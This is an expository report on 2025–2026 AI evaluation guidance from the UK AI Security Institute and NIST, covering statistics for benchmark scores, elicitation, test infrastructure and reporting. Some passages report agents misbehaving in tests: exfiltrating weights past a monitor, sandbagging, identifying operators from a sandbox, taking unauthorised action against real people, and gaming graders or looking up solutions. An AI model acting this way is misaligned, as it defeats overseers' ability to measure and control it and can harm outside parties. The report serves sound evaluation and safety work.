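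*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, states that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. The international network of AI institutes left red-teaming of safeguards out of its best practice document (NAAIMES, 2026), so that document contains no international successor to the UK principles.

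### The research agenda of May 2025

The AI Security Institute's research agenda, dated 6 May 2025, is a plan of work, not evaluation guidance. It doesn't set a procedure for other testers or specify what they should record, but it does explain why more guidance followed. The institute described a young field with no consensus on methods or terms, immature tools and "haphazard data analysis". One of the three ways it hoped to have an effect was by turning its findings into best practices, standards and protocols for developers and other governments.

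The agenda also describes some of the institute's methods. For cyber misuse, the institute had built more than 80 automated tests, but it found that these often missed the upper limit of what a model could do. It therefore had cyber and AI specialists work directly with a model, and measured the least human help an agent needed to finish a task. For loss of control, it had built 50 tasks testing the skills a system would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, the agent has to smuggle out a model's weights while doing legitimate work monitored by a second language model.

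Some of the planned research concerned sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The institute wanted to test three versions of this:

- a model that misbehaves so rarely that a small test would miss it;
- a model that waits until the date suggests that testing is over;
- a model that recognises a test and underperforms.

All three would undermine any guidance that assumes a model performs as well as it can when tested. By December 2025 the institute had compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an exercise where one team hid the behaviour and another looked for it. This work fits Kyle's promise to keep loss of control in the institute's remit.

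### Analysing the results: HiBayES

The institute had also planned to release a statistical package for tests with little data. Two days after the agenda came out, *HiBayES*, by institute researchers Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), described one, a hierarchical Bayesian framework for evaluation statistics.

They illustrate the problem with a developer who treats a score of 25% on some benchmark as the danger level. A model that scores 24.9% is hardly safer than one that scores 25.1%, and either could be on the wrong side of the threshold by luck. The score alone doesn't show how confident the developer can be that the model's true success rate is above 25%. Agent tests add to the uncertainty because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars, so testers run few of them. The results are also grouped, with repeated attempts at the same task and several tasks from the same subject.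 If a tester treats every attempt as independent evidence, the error margins come out too small.

HiBayES models the layers explicitly. In the simplest version, a model answers *n*ⱼ questions in domain *j* and has a chance *p*ⱼ of getting each one right:

Correctⱼ ~ Binomial(*n*ⱼ, *p*ⱼ)

logit(*p*ⱼ) = θⱼ

θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The logit converts a probability into the logarithm of the odds. The third line is the important one, since it treats the domains as related. Each θⱼ comes from a shared distribution with mean μ and spread σ, so the results in one domain inform the estimate for another. A domain with few questions moves towards the common average, while one with thousands hardly moves. Statisticians call this partial pooling. (NIST covered the wider family of such models in its statistical guidance of February 2026.)

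The procedure has five steps:

1. Specify the statistical model and its priors, which express what values seem plausible before the test, and check what results those priors would predict.
2. Prepare the data and estimate the model by random sampling. The default is four separate runs, each with 2,000 warm-up draws that the tester discards and another 2,000 to 4,000 that count.
3. Check that the sampling worked. The four runs should agree, which a statistic called R̂ indicates by coming out close to 1.00, and the software should report few or no numerical failures.
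4. Report the average estimate with an interval, usually 95%.
5. If the question calls for it, compare rival statistical models by how well each should predict new data.

Choosing priors gives the analyst some freedom to influence the result. Luettgau and colleagues answer that stating the priors openly lets others criticise them. The write-up therefore needs to include the priors and the sampling checks along with the estimate.

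In the first HiBayES example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimates its success rate at 47% for coding (interval 44–49%) and 84% for reasoning (83–85%). Pooling all the questions would give about 78% overall, because most of them were about reasoning. HiBayES instead puts the overall figure midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to cover both. That is more sensible if coding and reasoning matter equally, which the tester must decide.

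With this much data, the method changes few conclusions. When Luettgau and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, HiBayES and ordinary significance tests both found differences on the same two benchmarks. The case for HiBayES is stronger in their third example, an agent benchmark of 165 tasks with about ten attempts at each. Four models mostly passed all their attempts at a task or failed all of them, so ten attempts at one task gave much less information than single attempts at ten tasks. The researchers allowed for this by letting each task have its own success rate.

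Their rule that two models differ if their intervals do not overlap is reasonable, but their rule for equivalence is unsafe. They conclude that two models perform equally well if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one model scores between 48% and 52% and the other, after a handful of runs, between 25% and 75%. Under this rule, they count as equivalent, even though the tester has learned almost nothing about the second model. This is most likely with small samples, which the method is meant for. A tester would do better to calculate an interval for the difference between the models and decide beforehand how small a difference to treat as none.

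AISI's *Science of Evaluations* page lists a July 2025 framework for checking how reliably language models grade answers, and an October post on reading the full record of an agent's work as well as its score.

### Finding the best performance a model can give

A test for dangerous capabilities should find the most that someone could get a model to do. Drawing out that performance, called elicitation, can involve better prompts and tools, choosing the best of several answers, or having copies of the model criticise each other. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cited research finding that these techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would. But results were hard to compare between teams because each team worked in its own way.

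The institute spent two months standardising its own practice and published the result as a checklist on 16 July 2025. Before the experiment, the tester chooses a baseline and a type of analysis and runs a pilot. During it, the tester fixes serious faults, makes sure the tools work, and tries every prompting technique that might help. Afterwards, the tester reports failures as well as successes, in a consistent format. The institute also asked testers to avoid data leakage, where information from the final test gets into the tuning. The year before, *Early lessons* had already recommended separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

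In a hypothetical example, a team has 60 tasks for measuring how well an agent can break into web servers. It holds back 40 for the final test and tunes on the other 20.

1. *Baseline.* With a plain prompt and a command line, the agent solves 6 of the 20 tuning tasks, or 30%.
2. *Analysis and pilot.* The team decides that it will compare success rates on the 40 locked tasks, and does a short trial run.
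3. *Faults.* In the records of the trial, the team sees that the command line cuts off long outputs, so the agent never sees passwords it has found. The team repairs the tool.
4. *Techniques.* The team tries ten prompts. With the best one, the agent solves 12 of the 20 tuning tasks, or 60%.
5. *Final test.* The team makes no more changes and runs both versions on the 40 locked tasks. The original agent solves 12 (30%) and the tuned agent 18 (45%).

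The team appeared to have doubled the agent's success rate on the tuning tasks, but the gain was half as large on new tasks. The difference could come partly from hints in the winning prompt that happened to suit those 20 servers, and partly from luck. If all ten prompts were equally good and gave the agent a 40% chance on every task, it would solve 8 of 20 on average, but the best of the ten scores would average more than 11, or about 57%. On new tasks, the agent's success rate with the winning prompt would fall back to 40%.

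Even the 15-point gain is uncertain. If the two sets of runs are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about −6 to +36 points, so the team would need more tasks before claiming that the tuning helped.

Overestimating a dangerous capability can mislead, even though it may look like the safer mistake. If the team tunes one model on its test tasks and not another, it will rank them wrongly. If the score later drops only because a lucky run has ended, a developer could credit its safeguards. The tuning score is still informative in one way, because a real attacker may care about a single server and can keep adjusting until something works. The team could report both numbers, provided it labels them.

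METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI agents, gave similar advice earlier but distinguished between two kinds of failure. The tester may repair spurious failures, such as a crash in the test environment, even during the final test. If a failure reflects a real limit of the agent, the tester should try hard to overcome it on the tuning tasks but leave it alone in the final test.

In the example, the team would record the baseline, the split between tasks, the repair, all ten prompts with their scores, and both final results. Including the nine losing prompts lets readers allow for luck. The team should also note how much skill and computing power the tuning took, since AISI wanted elicitation results to reflect what different kinds of attacker could achieve. AISI described some parts of the checklist, especially those on writing prompts, as evolving norms.

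### The Engineering Playbook

The other documents assume that a tester already has somewhere to run a test. For agents this is a large job, because they execute untrusted code, call outside companies' models and use a lot of computing power. AISI observed that every team attempting serious evaluation builds this infrastructure from scratch and rarely documents it. On 18 June 2026 it released its Engineering Playbook, which explains its own system and links to the code where that is public. The Playbook has five layers:

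- *Evaluate* is the testing framework, designed so that others can reproduce a result and compare models from different companies.
- *Isolate* covers containment, which should match the risk of the test.
- *Connect* manages researchers' calls to model providers, so that an organisation can audit them and control costs.
- *Run* is the researcher's working platform, with its data and computing power.
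- *Scale* is for hosting the largest open-weight models on supercomputers.

A small team can adopt one layer of the design, and a new institute could copy all of it. Most of the records to keep are created automatically. Inspect, the institute's testing software, saves a detailed log of each evaluation, and the Connect layer makes calls to models auditable. AISI also built an extension, Inspect Cyber, to give tests of agents' hacking ability a common structure, because differences in set-up had made results hard to reproduce.

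There is some evidence that outsiders use these tools. According to the institute's announcement of the Playbook, Apollo Research abandoned its own testing framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR built its platform on Inspect. The institute was unlikely to mention groups that had tried Inspect and given up in such an announcement. Both examples also concern the software, which had been public for two years, so they are little evidence of whether anyone follows the Playbook.

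Isolation proved the hardest part to get right. In April 2026 the institute placed an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and despite countermeasures the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the human operators was. After releasing the Playbook, the institute disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken prolonged, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made since and the work that remained. Anyone who copied the Isolate layer in June has reason to check it against that account.

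### What the institute went on studying

AISI's research was broader than its guidance. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is a public summary of its evaluations. The report doesn't explain how to run tests, but it gives a fair idea of the research's scope, with chapters on agents, capabilities in key domains, safeguards, loss of control, societal impacts and open-source models. For autonomy, the institute measured basic precursor skills and simplified forms of self-replication and AI research. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* led with safeguards, which could give readers a narrower idea of what the report covers.

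The institute devoted much more of its public output to cyber security in 2026. It published about a dozen posts on the subject, including evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and of GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

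The institute found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changed its measured capability and how fast the whole field appeared to be improving, so a report that omits the limit is hard to interpret. In July it also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, a good reason to follow its advice on reading the records. Both findings qualify the elicitation checklist from a year earlier, though neither amounts to a procedure.

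The institute continued to study societal effects on a smaller scale. In September 2025 it published a large study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, and that December *Science* published its experiments on how AI models persuade people. In June 2026 it released RealityTest, a benchmark in five languages that measures whether AI systems admit what they are when a user asks. It had also started a programme on societal resilience, which it described in its agenda as new for 2025.

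These studies show that the institute kept some of its work outside security. A sceptic could still count persuasion as a security subject, because it has obvious uses in fraud and political interference. It is harder to count the institute's pilot study of how much AI raises productivity at work, published in February 2026, as security research.

### Subjects without new guidance

Bias is the clearest gap. The posts that AISI listed between February 2025 and late October 2026 include no guidance on testing for it and no successor to the career-advice experiment. One would expect this from Kyle's statement, but the institute had already stopped writing about bias before he made it.

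The lack of guidance on testing for chemical and biological misuse is more surprising, because weapons were central to the new remit. The institute published two biology studies on 26 October 2026, one on filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data and one on whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools. Both report results without setting out a general method. There is also no new guide to writing question sets. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen (2024), is still the main one.

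The institute published more on criminal misuse and loss of control. In February 2026 it published a framework for measuring how far text-based models can assist in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios, whereas its earlier test measured whether models comply with single requests. On loss of control, it published a paper on evaluating control measures for AI agents in April 2025 and released ControlArena, a software library for such experiments, in October 2025.

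These gaps come from a list of blog posts, which is weak evidence for what the institute has not written. It may have advised developers privately or contributed to documents that other bodies published. Secrecy likely explains the gaps in chemistry and biology, since the institute said in its agenda that it would not discuss the details of that work. It does not explain the gap on bias well, because a published bias test gives an attacker nothing to use.

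## January 2026: NIST's draft practices for benchmark evaluations

On 30 January 2026 CAISI published a first draft of its own testing guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), for public comment. In an automated benchmark, a program gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. In NIST's announcement, CAISI wrote that consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible were "only beginning to emerge". It based the draft partly on its experience testing frontier models with American organisations.

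CAISI wrote AI 800-2 for technical staff at any organisation that evaluates AI systems, whether it builds them, uses them or tests them for others. AI 800-1, the paused draft on misuse, was for developers of the most capable models and used security terms such as attackers, threat profiles and marginal risk. AI 800-2 uses measurement terms instead, and its practices apply equally to tests of form-filling and hacking.

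CAISI also hoped to help people who read evaluation reports and decide what to buy. This fits the Action Plan's recommendation that NIST help agencies run their own evaluations, although CAISI did not mention the plan in its announcement. In March the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, enlisted CAISI to help it choose and interpret benchmarks, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. The practices are optional advice on measurement. The headline of *Agents IA* (2026), from the French-language technology site DCOD, poorly describes them as NIST "imposing" its first security standards.

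### When a benchmark is the wrong test

CAISI called benchmarks a common tool that may be particularly useful to an organisation short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledged that they cannot meet every objective. According to ExecutiveGov, which covers US government contracting, CAISI considers them suitable for structured tasks that have verifiable answers and stay the same over time. They are a poor choice where quality is subjective, where conditions keep changing, or where a person works alongside the model.

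A program can check whether code passes its tests, but it cannot easily check whether a letter to a bereaved family is tactful. Benchmark questions about current tax rules go out of date. Benchmarks also cannot measure uplift, because that requires watching people work with the model. CAISI said in January that it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation, and it published its draft on uplift in November.

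The limit on subjective tasks is not absolute. The UK institute automated the marking of open answers by having a second language model grade them against an expert's rubric. The accuracy of the scores then depends on how well that model grades.

### Choosing what to measure

CAISI organised the practices into three stages, and the first begins with a clear objective. This guards against a vague construct, which is the quality a test is supposed to measure. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), explains construct validity as whether the metrics measure what they claim to. "Coding ability" could mean solving short puzzles or maintaining a large program that other people wrote. A model can be good at one and bad at the other, so an evaluator who sets out to measure coding ability in general will end up measuring whatever the chosen benchmark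 contains.

The objective should also determine which level of performance matters. A company choosing an office assistant cares about typical results, while someone assessing a dangerous capability wants to know the most a model can do. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes CAISI's observation that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". CAISI called measuring worst-case behaviour an emerging practice and asked commenters to help it distinguish emerging practices from established ones.

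After setting the objective, the evaluator picks a benchmark to match. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI distinguishes between benchmarks that measure an ability directly and those that serve as a proxy for it. A proxy is useful only if its scores rise and fall with the ability it stands for. An evaluator who forgets this may report a high score on medical exam questions as evidence that a model can advise patients.

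An evaluator who finds no suitable benchmark has to build a test. NIST covered this in a separate draft in August 2026, the TEVV-Athlon framework. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a four-stage method for organisations that want their own assessments instead of one-size-fits-all tests.

The test items may also be contaminated, meaning that the model saw them in training. DCOD describes one precaution, the "canary string", a unique sequence of characters that lets an evaluator check for this. Benchmark developers put the string in their files, and if a model can reproduce it, the model has probably trained on them. The model may still have seen the questions even if it cannot reproduce the string, because people copy questions to other websites without it.

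### Running the test

The second stage covers the evaluation protocol, which is the set of choices about how to run the benchmark. Princeton University lists four principles from the draft for designing a protocol: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation. ExecutiveGov also mentions guarding against cheating. These principles sometimes conflict, which causes most of the practical difficulty of running a benchmark.

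Comparability is meant to prevent settings that favour one model. Giving every model the same prompt and tools may not achieve this, because a prompt written with one model in mind may handicap another. CAISI's mathematics tests of GLM-5.2 later showed how much a developer's own prompt can affect results. Performance optimisation allows the evaluator to tune the set-up for each model, as in the UK institute's elicitation checklist, but the comparison becomes unfair if one model gets much more tuning than another.

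Limiting an agent's token use controls the evaluator's costs and makes comparisons between models fairer. DCOD gives the example of a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens on the text an agent takes in and produces. The weighting presumably allows for the different prices of input and output. Without a limit, one model can beat another simply by using far more computing power, but a tight limit penalises a model that would have succeeded with a slightly higher one. Evaluators should report the limit along with the score.

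External validity means that a test reflects the conditions in which people will use the system. It conflicts with preventing cheating, most obviously over internet access. Many agents will have internet access in real use, so a test without it may understate their abilities, but an agent that has it can look up the answers.

In a separate study of records from agent tests, CAISI had divided cheating into two kinds. In "solution contamination", a model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer. Some agents found walkthroughs of hacking challenges online, and others looked up later versions of the code they were supposed to repair. In "grader gaming", a model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to get a high mark without doing the task as intended. On cyber tasks, some models crashed the target server with a generic flood of traffic instead of finding a particular flaw. On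 coding tasks, some switched off the checks in a program or added code that worked only for the tests.

To catch such cases, CAISI used an automated tool to review the transcripts (full records of what the models did) alongside the official solutions to the tasks. It recommended that benchmark developers supply solutions in a consistent, machine-readable format to make such reviews easier. A cheating agent would look for these solutions, so CAISI suggested that developers might share them only on request.

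Other advice in this stage concerns settings that can change a score without anyone noticing. An evaluator should document the model's reasoning effort and its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. For agents, the draft's settings also include the scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools), the budget and the rule for when to stop, according to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026). Since a small change in a prompt's wording can alter the results, CAISI also discusses sensitivity analysis, in which the evaluator varies a setting and sees how much the score changes.

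Evaluators should also track results over time and look for bugs. A model may appear unable to do a task because a tool was broken or the answer key was wrong, and finding this out requires reading the failures. Tracking also matters because an evaluator who repairs and reruns a test until the score looks right, without recording the earlier attempts, can mislead readers even if every statement in the report is true.

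### Reporting the result

The third stage starts with the uncertainty in scores. CAISI names two sources of variation that add together: a model may answer the same question differently each time, and a different sample of questions would have given a different score. The error margin leaves out variation from choices the evaluator didn't vary, such as the prompt format if only one was used. AI 800-3, NIST's February 2026 guidance, covers the statistics in detail.

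CAISI advises evaluators to share details and data, and to consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals. It treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Transcripts let outsiders look for cheating and broken tools that a score doesn't show. DCOD notes that confidentiality limits how much an evaluator can disclose.

The last practice is to qualify claims so that nobody concludes more than the test can support. For example, if a model solves 60% of a benchmark's programming problems, that result applies only to those problems under those settings and doesn't show that the model can do 60% of a programmer's job.

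A report in keeping with this advice would contain at least the following:

- *Model version.* Give the exact version and the dates of the test, because a company may update a model without changing its name.
- *Prompts.* Print them in full, including any that the developer supplied for its own model.
- *Tools.* Describe the scaffolding and say whether the model had internet access.
- *Sampling settings.* State the temperature, the reasoning effort and the number of attempts at each item.
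- *Budget.* Give the limits on tokens, time or steps, and say how the scoring treats a model that runs out.
- *Scoring.* Explain the rule and any departure from the benchmark's official one.
- *Exclusions.* List any items or runs left out, with the reason, and say whether the evaluator made that decision before seeing the scores.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro includes a good example of the note on scoring. Beside the result for ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, CAISI explained that it had reported the mean score across tasks, which differs from the official method. Without the note, a reader could have been misled by comparing the figure with official scores.

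### A worked example

Suppose a pensions agency is considering two language models, A and B, to search its records. A caseworker will type a request, such as "the letter in which Mrs Hall changed her bank details", and the model will use the agency's search tool to find the document.

No public benchmark resembles this task, but the agency has 230 unpublished requests that its records staff wrote years ago to test an older search engine. Each has one correct document. The agency sets aside 20 for adjusting the prompt and drops 10 whose documents it has since destroyed. Of the remaining 200, 150 concern typed documents and 50 concern scans of handwriting. The table compares the agency's report with one that a hastier team might have written. All the numbers are invented.

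| Entry | Faulty report | Sound report |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Find out which model is better at search | Estimate how often each model finds the document a caseworker asks for, to choose one for a supervised trial |
| Benchmark | Public questions about encyclopaedia articles | 200 unpublished requests for the agency's own documents |
| Model version | "Model A" and "Model B" | Exact version of each, with test dates |
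| Prompts | The agency's prompt for A, the seller's for B | One prompt for both, printed in full, after equal tuning on the 20 spare requests |
| Tools | Not stated | The agency's search tool, no internet, answer key stored out of reach |
| Sampling settings | Default reasoning effort for A, highest for B, one attempt | Medium reasoning effort and the same temperature for both, three attempts per request |
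| Budget | No limit | 20 searches and 50,000 tokens per attempt; running out counts as a failure |
| Scoring | Correct if the right document is anywhere in the model's list | Correct if the right document is among the first three |
| Exclusions | Not stated | 10 requests for destroyed documents, dropped before testing |
| Result | A 89%, B 94% | A 78%, B 72%; difference 6 points (95% interval −1 to 13). Typed: A 90%, B 76%. Handwritten: A 42%, B 60% |
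| Claim | B is the best model for searching government records | On these requests, A did better with typed documents and B with handwriting. The overall difference could be due to chance. The test does not cover other agencies' records or unsupervised use |

In the faulty report, B's five-point lead could have come from the seller's prompt, the extra reasoning, or B having seen more of the encyclopaedia in training. The scoring rule is a more serious flaw, because a model that returned every document in the collection would score 100%. That would be grader gaming, whether or not the model's training had encouraged it. If the team had left the answer key in a searchable folder, an agent could also have found it, which would be solution contamination.

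The separate results for typed and handwritten documents matter more than the total. Handwriting makes up a quarter of the test. If it makes up half of what caseworkers request, A would find 66% of the documents and B 68%, reversing their ranking. The agency therefore needs to check its request logs before it chooses.

### What commenters wanted changed

CAISI took comments until 31 March 2026 and said it did not plan to publish them. The only comments available are therefore those that organisations posted themselves, and there is no way to tell how representative they are.

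The most detailed criticism came from researchers at Princeton University. They praised the three-stage structure but objected that CAISI focused on capability, usually measured as accuracy, and gave too little attention to reliability. NIST's own Risk Management Framework treats "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI. The researchers wanted CAISI to make reliability both a standard objective, alongside capability, and a fifth principle of protocol design.

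They divided reliability into four parts:

- consistency, or whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task;
- robustness to changes in wording, data formats or equipment;
- predictability, or whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail;
- safety, which here means how much harm its failures do.

The researchers drew their evidence from more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Agents often coped with equipment failures but did worse when someone reworded the same request. Most could not tell the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers called their findings preliminary and were recommending their own framework, but the underlying point does not depend on their data.

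Two agents can each score 70% in different ways. One always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has a 70% chance of success on every task. A single run cannot distinguish them, but over five attempts the first gets a perfect record on 70% of the tasks and the second on only about 17% (0.7⁵). The first agent's owner can avoid giving it the tasks it fails, whereas the second agent's owner cannot predict which attempts will fail.

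The researchers therefore ran every task five times and wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement. CAISI had treated the number of attempts as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. CAISI's view is better for estimating average accuracy. The agent benchmark in the HiBayES paper supports it, since extra attempts at the same task added little. But the Princeton researchers found that agents often gave different outcomes on the same task. How much repetition is worthwhile therefore depends on the model and the benchmark, and an evaluator could find out with a small pilot. If an agent will act without supervision, though, the buyer also needs to know how consistent it is, which only repeated runs can measure.

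They similarly asked CAISI to have evaluators say whether their claims are about using an agent to assist a person who checks its work or to replace that person. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough for the first use but not the second.

Two of their other findings support practices already in the draft. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, wrong answer keys distorted predictability scores because an agent that confidently gave the right answer appeared overconfident. When the researchers kept only verified tasks, these scores improved for almost every agent, which is a strong argument for looking for bugs before drawing conclusions. They also used a language model to check τ-bench transcripts against rules such as verifying a customer's identity. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the final scores would not have revealed.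 They therefore wanted CAISI to present transcripts as necessary for judging an agent's safety, not only as an aid to reproducing the test.

The Box Commons, a little-known organisation, expected evaluation results to be used increasingly in certification, regulatory compliance and insurance, and wanted CAISI to address those uses. It also asked for behavioural safety to be a distinct field of evaluation and for CAISI to acknowledge that some people who rely on the results have no technical training. The last request is sensible, because an insurer who sees a score of 94% may not read the test settings reported with it, but it would take CAISI well beyond advice for technical staff.

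On the last day of the comment period, a coalition of civil rights and civil society organisations commended the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, and offered comments to "strengthen and expand" it (National Fair Housing Alliance, *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, 2026). They mistakenly credited the work to the "Center for AI Safety and Innovation", although Lutnick had removed "Safety" from the name.

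### Present status

No final version of AI 800-2 seems to have appeared by late November 2026, and there is no sign that NIST has renumbered the draft. NIST did use a different kind of number for CAISI's next evaluation draft, on uplift, which it released on 24 November as SP 2400-801, with comments open until 22 February. AI 800-2 could reappear in that series.

The institute produced a second draft of AI 800-1 about four months after comments closed on the first. Twice as long has passed since comments closed on AI 800-2, with no apparent official step, so it can provisionally be considered paused. The wider project has not stopped, since CAISI said in January that it would write further guidelines, and the uplift draft is of that kind.

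In July 2026 the international network of AI institutes (NAAIMES) referred readers to the draft as it stood for advice on testing agents. In the same passage, the network recommended the Princeton researchers' reliability study, the critics' alternative to the draft.

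## February 2026: NIST's statistical guidance

About three weeks after CAISI released its draft on benchmarks, NIST published AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It addresses the narrower problem of what a benchmark score estimates and how wide its error margin should be. Unlike AI 800-1 and AI 800-2, which were drafts for comment, it is a finished publication. It reads more like a research paper than a list of practices, and the benchmarks it uses cover science, reasoning and general knowledge, not weapons or hacking. The publication fits the Action Plan's recommendation that NIST support the science of measuring AI.

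In its announcement, *New Report*, NIST said that common ways of analysing benchmarks rest on unstated assumptions, confuse different notions of performance, or get the uncertainty wrong. It recommended that evaluators choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions.

### Two kinds of accuracy

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 benchmark questions correctly. "60% accuracy" could mean either of two things.

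*Benchmark accuracy* is the model's performance on these 100 questions. It is uncertain only because the model may answer the same question differently each time, so a tester could measure it almost exactly by running the benchmark enough times.

*Generalized accuracy* is the expected performance on the wider set of questions that these 100 represent. It has a second source of uncertainty, because another 100 questions of the same kind might have been easier or harder. The best estimate may still be 60%, but its margin of error is wider.

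Benchmark accuracy is enough for a company checking whether an update has made a model worse on its fixed acceptance test, or for a laboratory trying to reproduce someone else's score. It is also enough in the rare case where the only questions that matter are the ones in the benchmark. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the examples of a driving theory test whose questions are public and of particular unsolved problems in mathematics.

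Most other decisions need generalized accuracy. The pensions agency in the earlier example was choosing a model for requests that caseworkers had not yet typed. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon also needs generalized accuracy, because an attacker's questions will not come from the test.

Wang, a researcher at Meta, thinks nearly all evaluations are of this second kind. He criticises the developers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents, for publishing intervals that leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. NIST let evaluators decide whether to include that uncertainty and asked only that they state their decision in the report. NIST's rule seems better, since a narrow interval is misleading only if readers think it covers more than it does.

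### Calculating the margins

Let a benchmark have *n* questions, and let a tester run each one *K* times. The model's chance of answering question *i* correctly is *p*ᵢ. If the runs are independent, the standard errors are

SE(benchmark) = √( mean[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)] / *nK* )

SE(generalized) = √( mean[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)] / *nK* + Var(*p*ᵢ) / *n* )

Wang derives the first for a fixed set of questions. The second follows from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which splits the variance of a score into a part from the questions and a part from the runs. The term *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) measures how much the answers to one question vary between runs. It is largest when the model is right half the time, and zero when the model is always right or always wrong. Var(*p*ᵢ) measures how much the success rates differ between questions. A 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

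In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 questions, a model attempts each question 10 times. Its chance of success is 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.3 on the other half.

1. Its accuracy is the average of 0.9 and 0.3, or 60%.
2. The run-to-run term is 0.09 for the easy questions and 0.21 for the hard ones, which averages 0.15. Dividing by 1,000 answers gives 0.00015.
3. The square root is 0.0122, so the margin for benchmark accuracy is about 2.4 points.
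4. Each success rate is 0.3 away from the average, so Var(*p*ᵢ) is 0.09. Dividing by 100 questions gives 0.0009.
5. The sum of the two parts is 0.00105 and its square root is 0.0324, so the margin for generalized accuracy is about 6.4 points.

The next table shows what happens if the tester spends more or less on the same kind of test.

| Questions | Runs of each | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
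|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | ±7.6 | ±9.6 |
| 100 | 10 | ±2.4 | ±6.4 |
| 100 | 100 | ±0.8 | ±5.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | ±2.4 | ±3.0 |

More runs can shrink the first margin almost to zero, but they cannot bring the second below 5.9 points, because the tester still has only 100 questions. The second and fourth rows both use 1,000 answers. For generalized accuracy, it is much better to get those answers from 1,000 different questions, if the tester has that many.

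A tester who runs 100 questions 10 times and treats all 1,000 answers as independent will calculate a margin of 3.0 points. That is too wide for benchmark accuracy and less than half as wide as it should be for generalized accuracy. Miller warns against this pooling. He recommends averaging the runs of each question, then dividing the standard deviation of the 100 averages by the square root of 100, which gives the standard error for generalized accuracy. The standard error for benchmark accuracy requires at least two runs, because one answer to a question doesn't show how much the answers vary.

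Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero to remove run-to-run variation. At that setting the model always gives its most likely answer, which changes what the tester is measuring. If the questions in the example were true-or-false and the model answered immediately, at temperature zero it would always get the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong. The margin for benchmark accuracy would be zero, but accuracy would fall to 50% and the generalized margin would grow to 9.8 points.

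### When one model leads another

Suppose that a second model, B, scores 64% on the same benchmark, 4 points ahead of the first model, A. Whether this establishes that B is more accurate depends on which accuracy the tester means and on which questions B gained its points. The table compares two cases. In the first, B is 4 points better than A on every question. In the second, B is 24 points better on the half that is harder for A and 16 points worse on the other half.

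| Where B gained its lead | Margin on the difference, these questions | Similar questions, unpaired | Similar questions, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points on every question | ±3.3 | ±9.0 | ±3.3 |
| +24 on the hard half, −16 on the easy half | ±3.8 | ±7.3 | ±5.4 |

On these 100 questions, B is ahead in both cases, since its 4-point lead is larger than either margin of error. The unpaired calculation, which adds the variances of the two models' generalized scores, doesn't establish which model is ahead in either case. In the first case, the interval for B's lead runs from −5 to +13 points.

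But the unpaired calculation ignores the fact that A and B answered the same questions, and so allows for the possibility that B's were easier. A paired calculation looks at the difference on each question and replaces the separate variances of the success rates with the variance of *p*(B) − *p*(A). If B is better by the same amount on every question, that variance is zero and B's lead would hold on similar questions too. If B's advantage depends on the type of question, a new set with more easy questions could reverse the ranking.

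The tester therefore cannot judge a lead by whether two published error bars overlap. The calculation requires the results for each question, which is a good reason to publish them, as CAISI had suggested in AI 800-2. For HumanEval, a coding benchmark of 164 questions, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points before an unpaired test of single answers finds a significant difference. With pairing and averaging over many runs, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

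Comparing many models also increases the chance of false positives. Twenty-two models make 231 pairs, and even if all the models were equally good, tests at the usual 5% level would show one model significantly ahead of the other in about 12 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) handles this with a single statistical model for all the scores. When there are only two language models, this method reduces to Miller's paired calculation.

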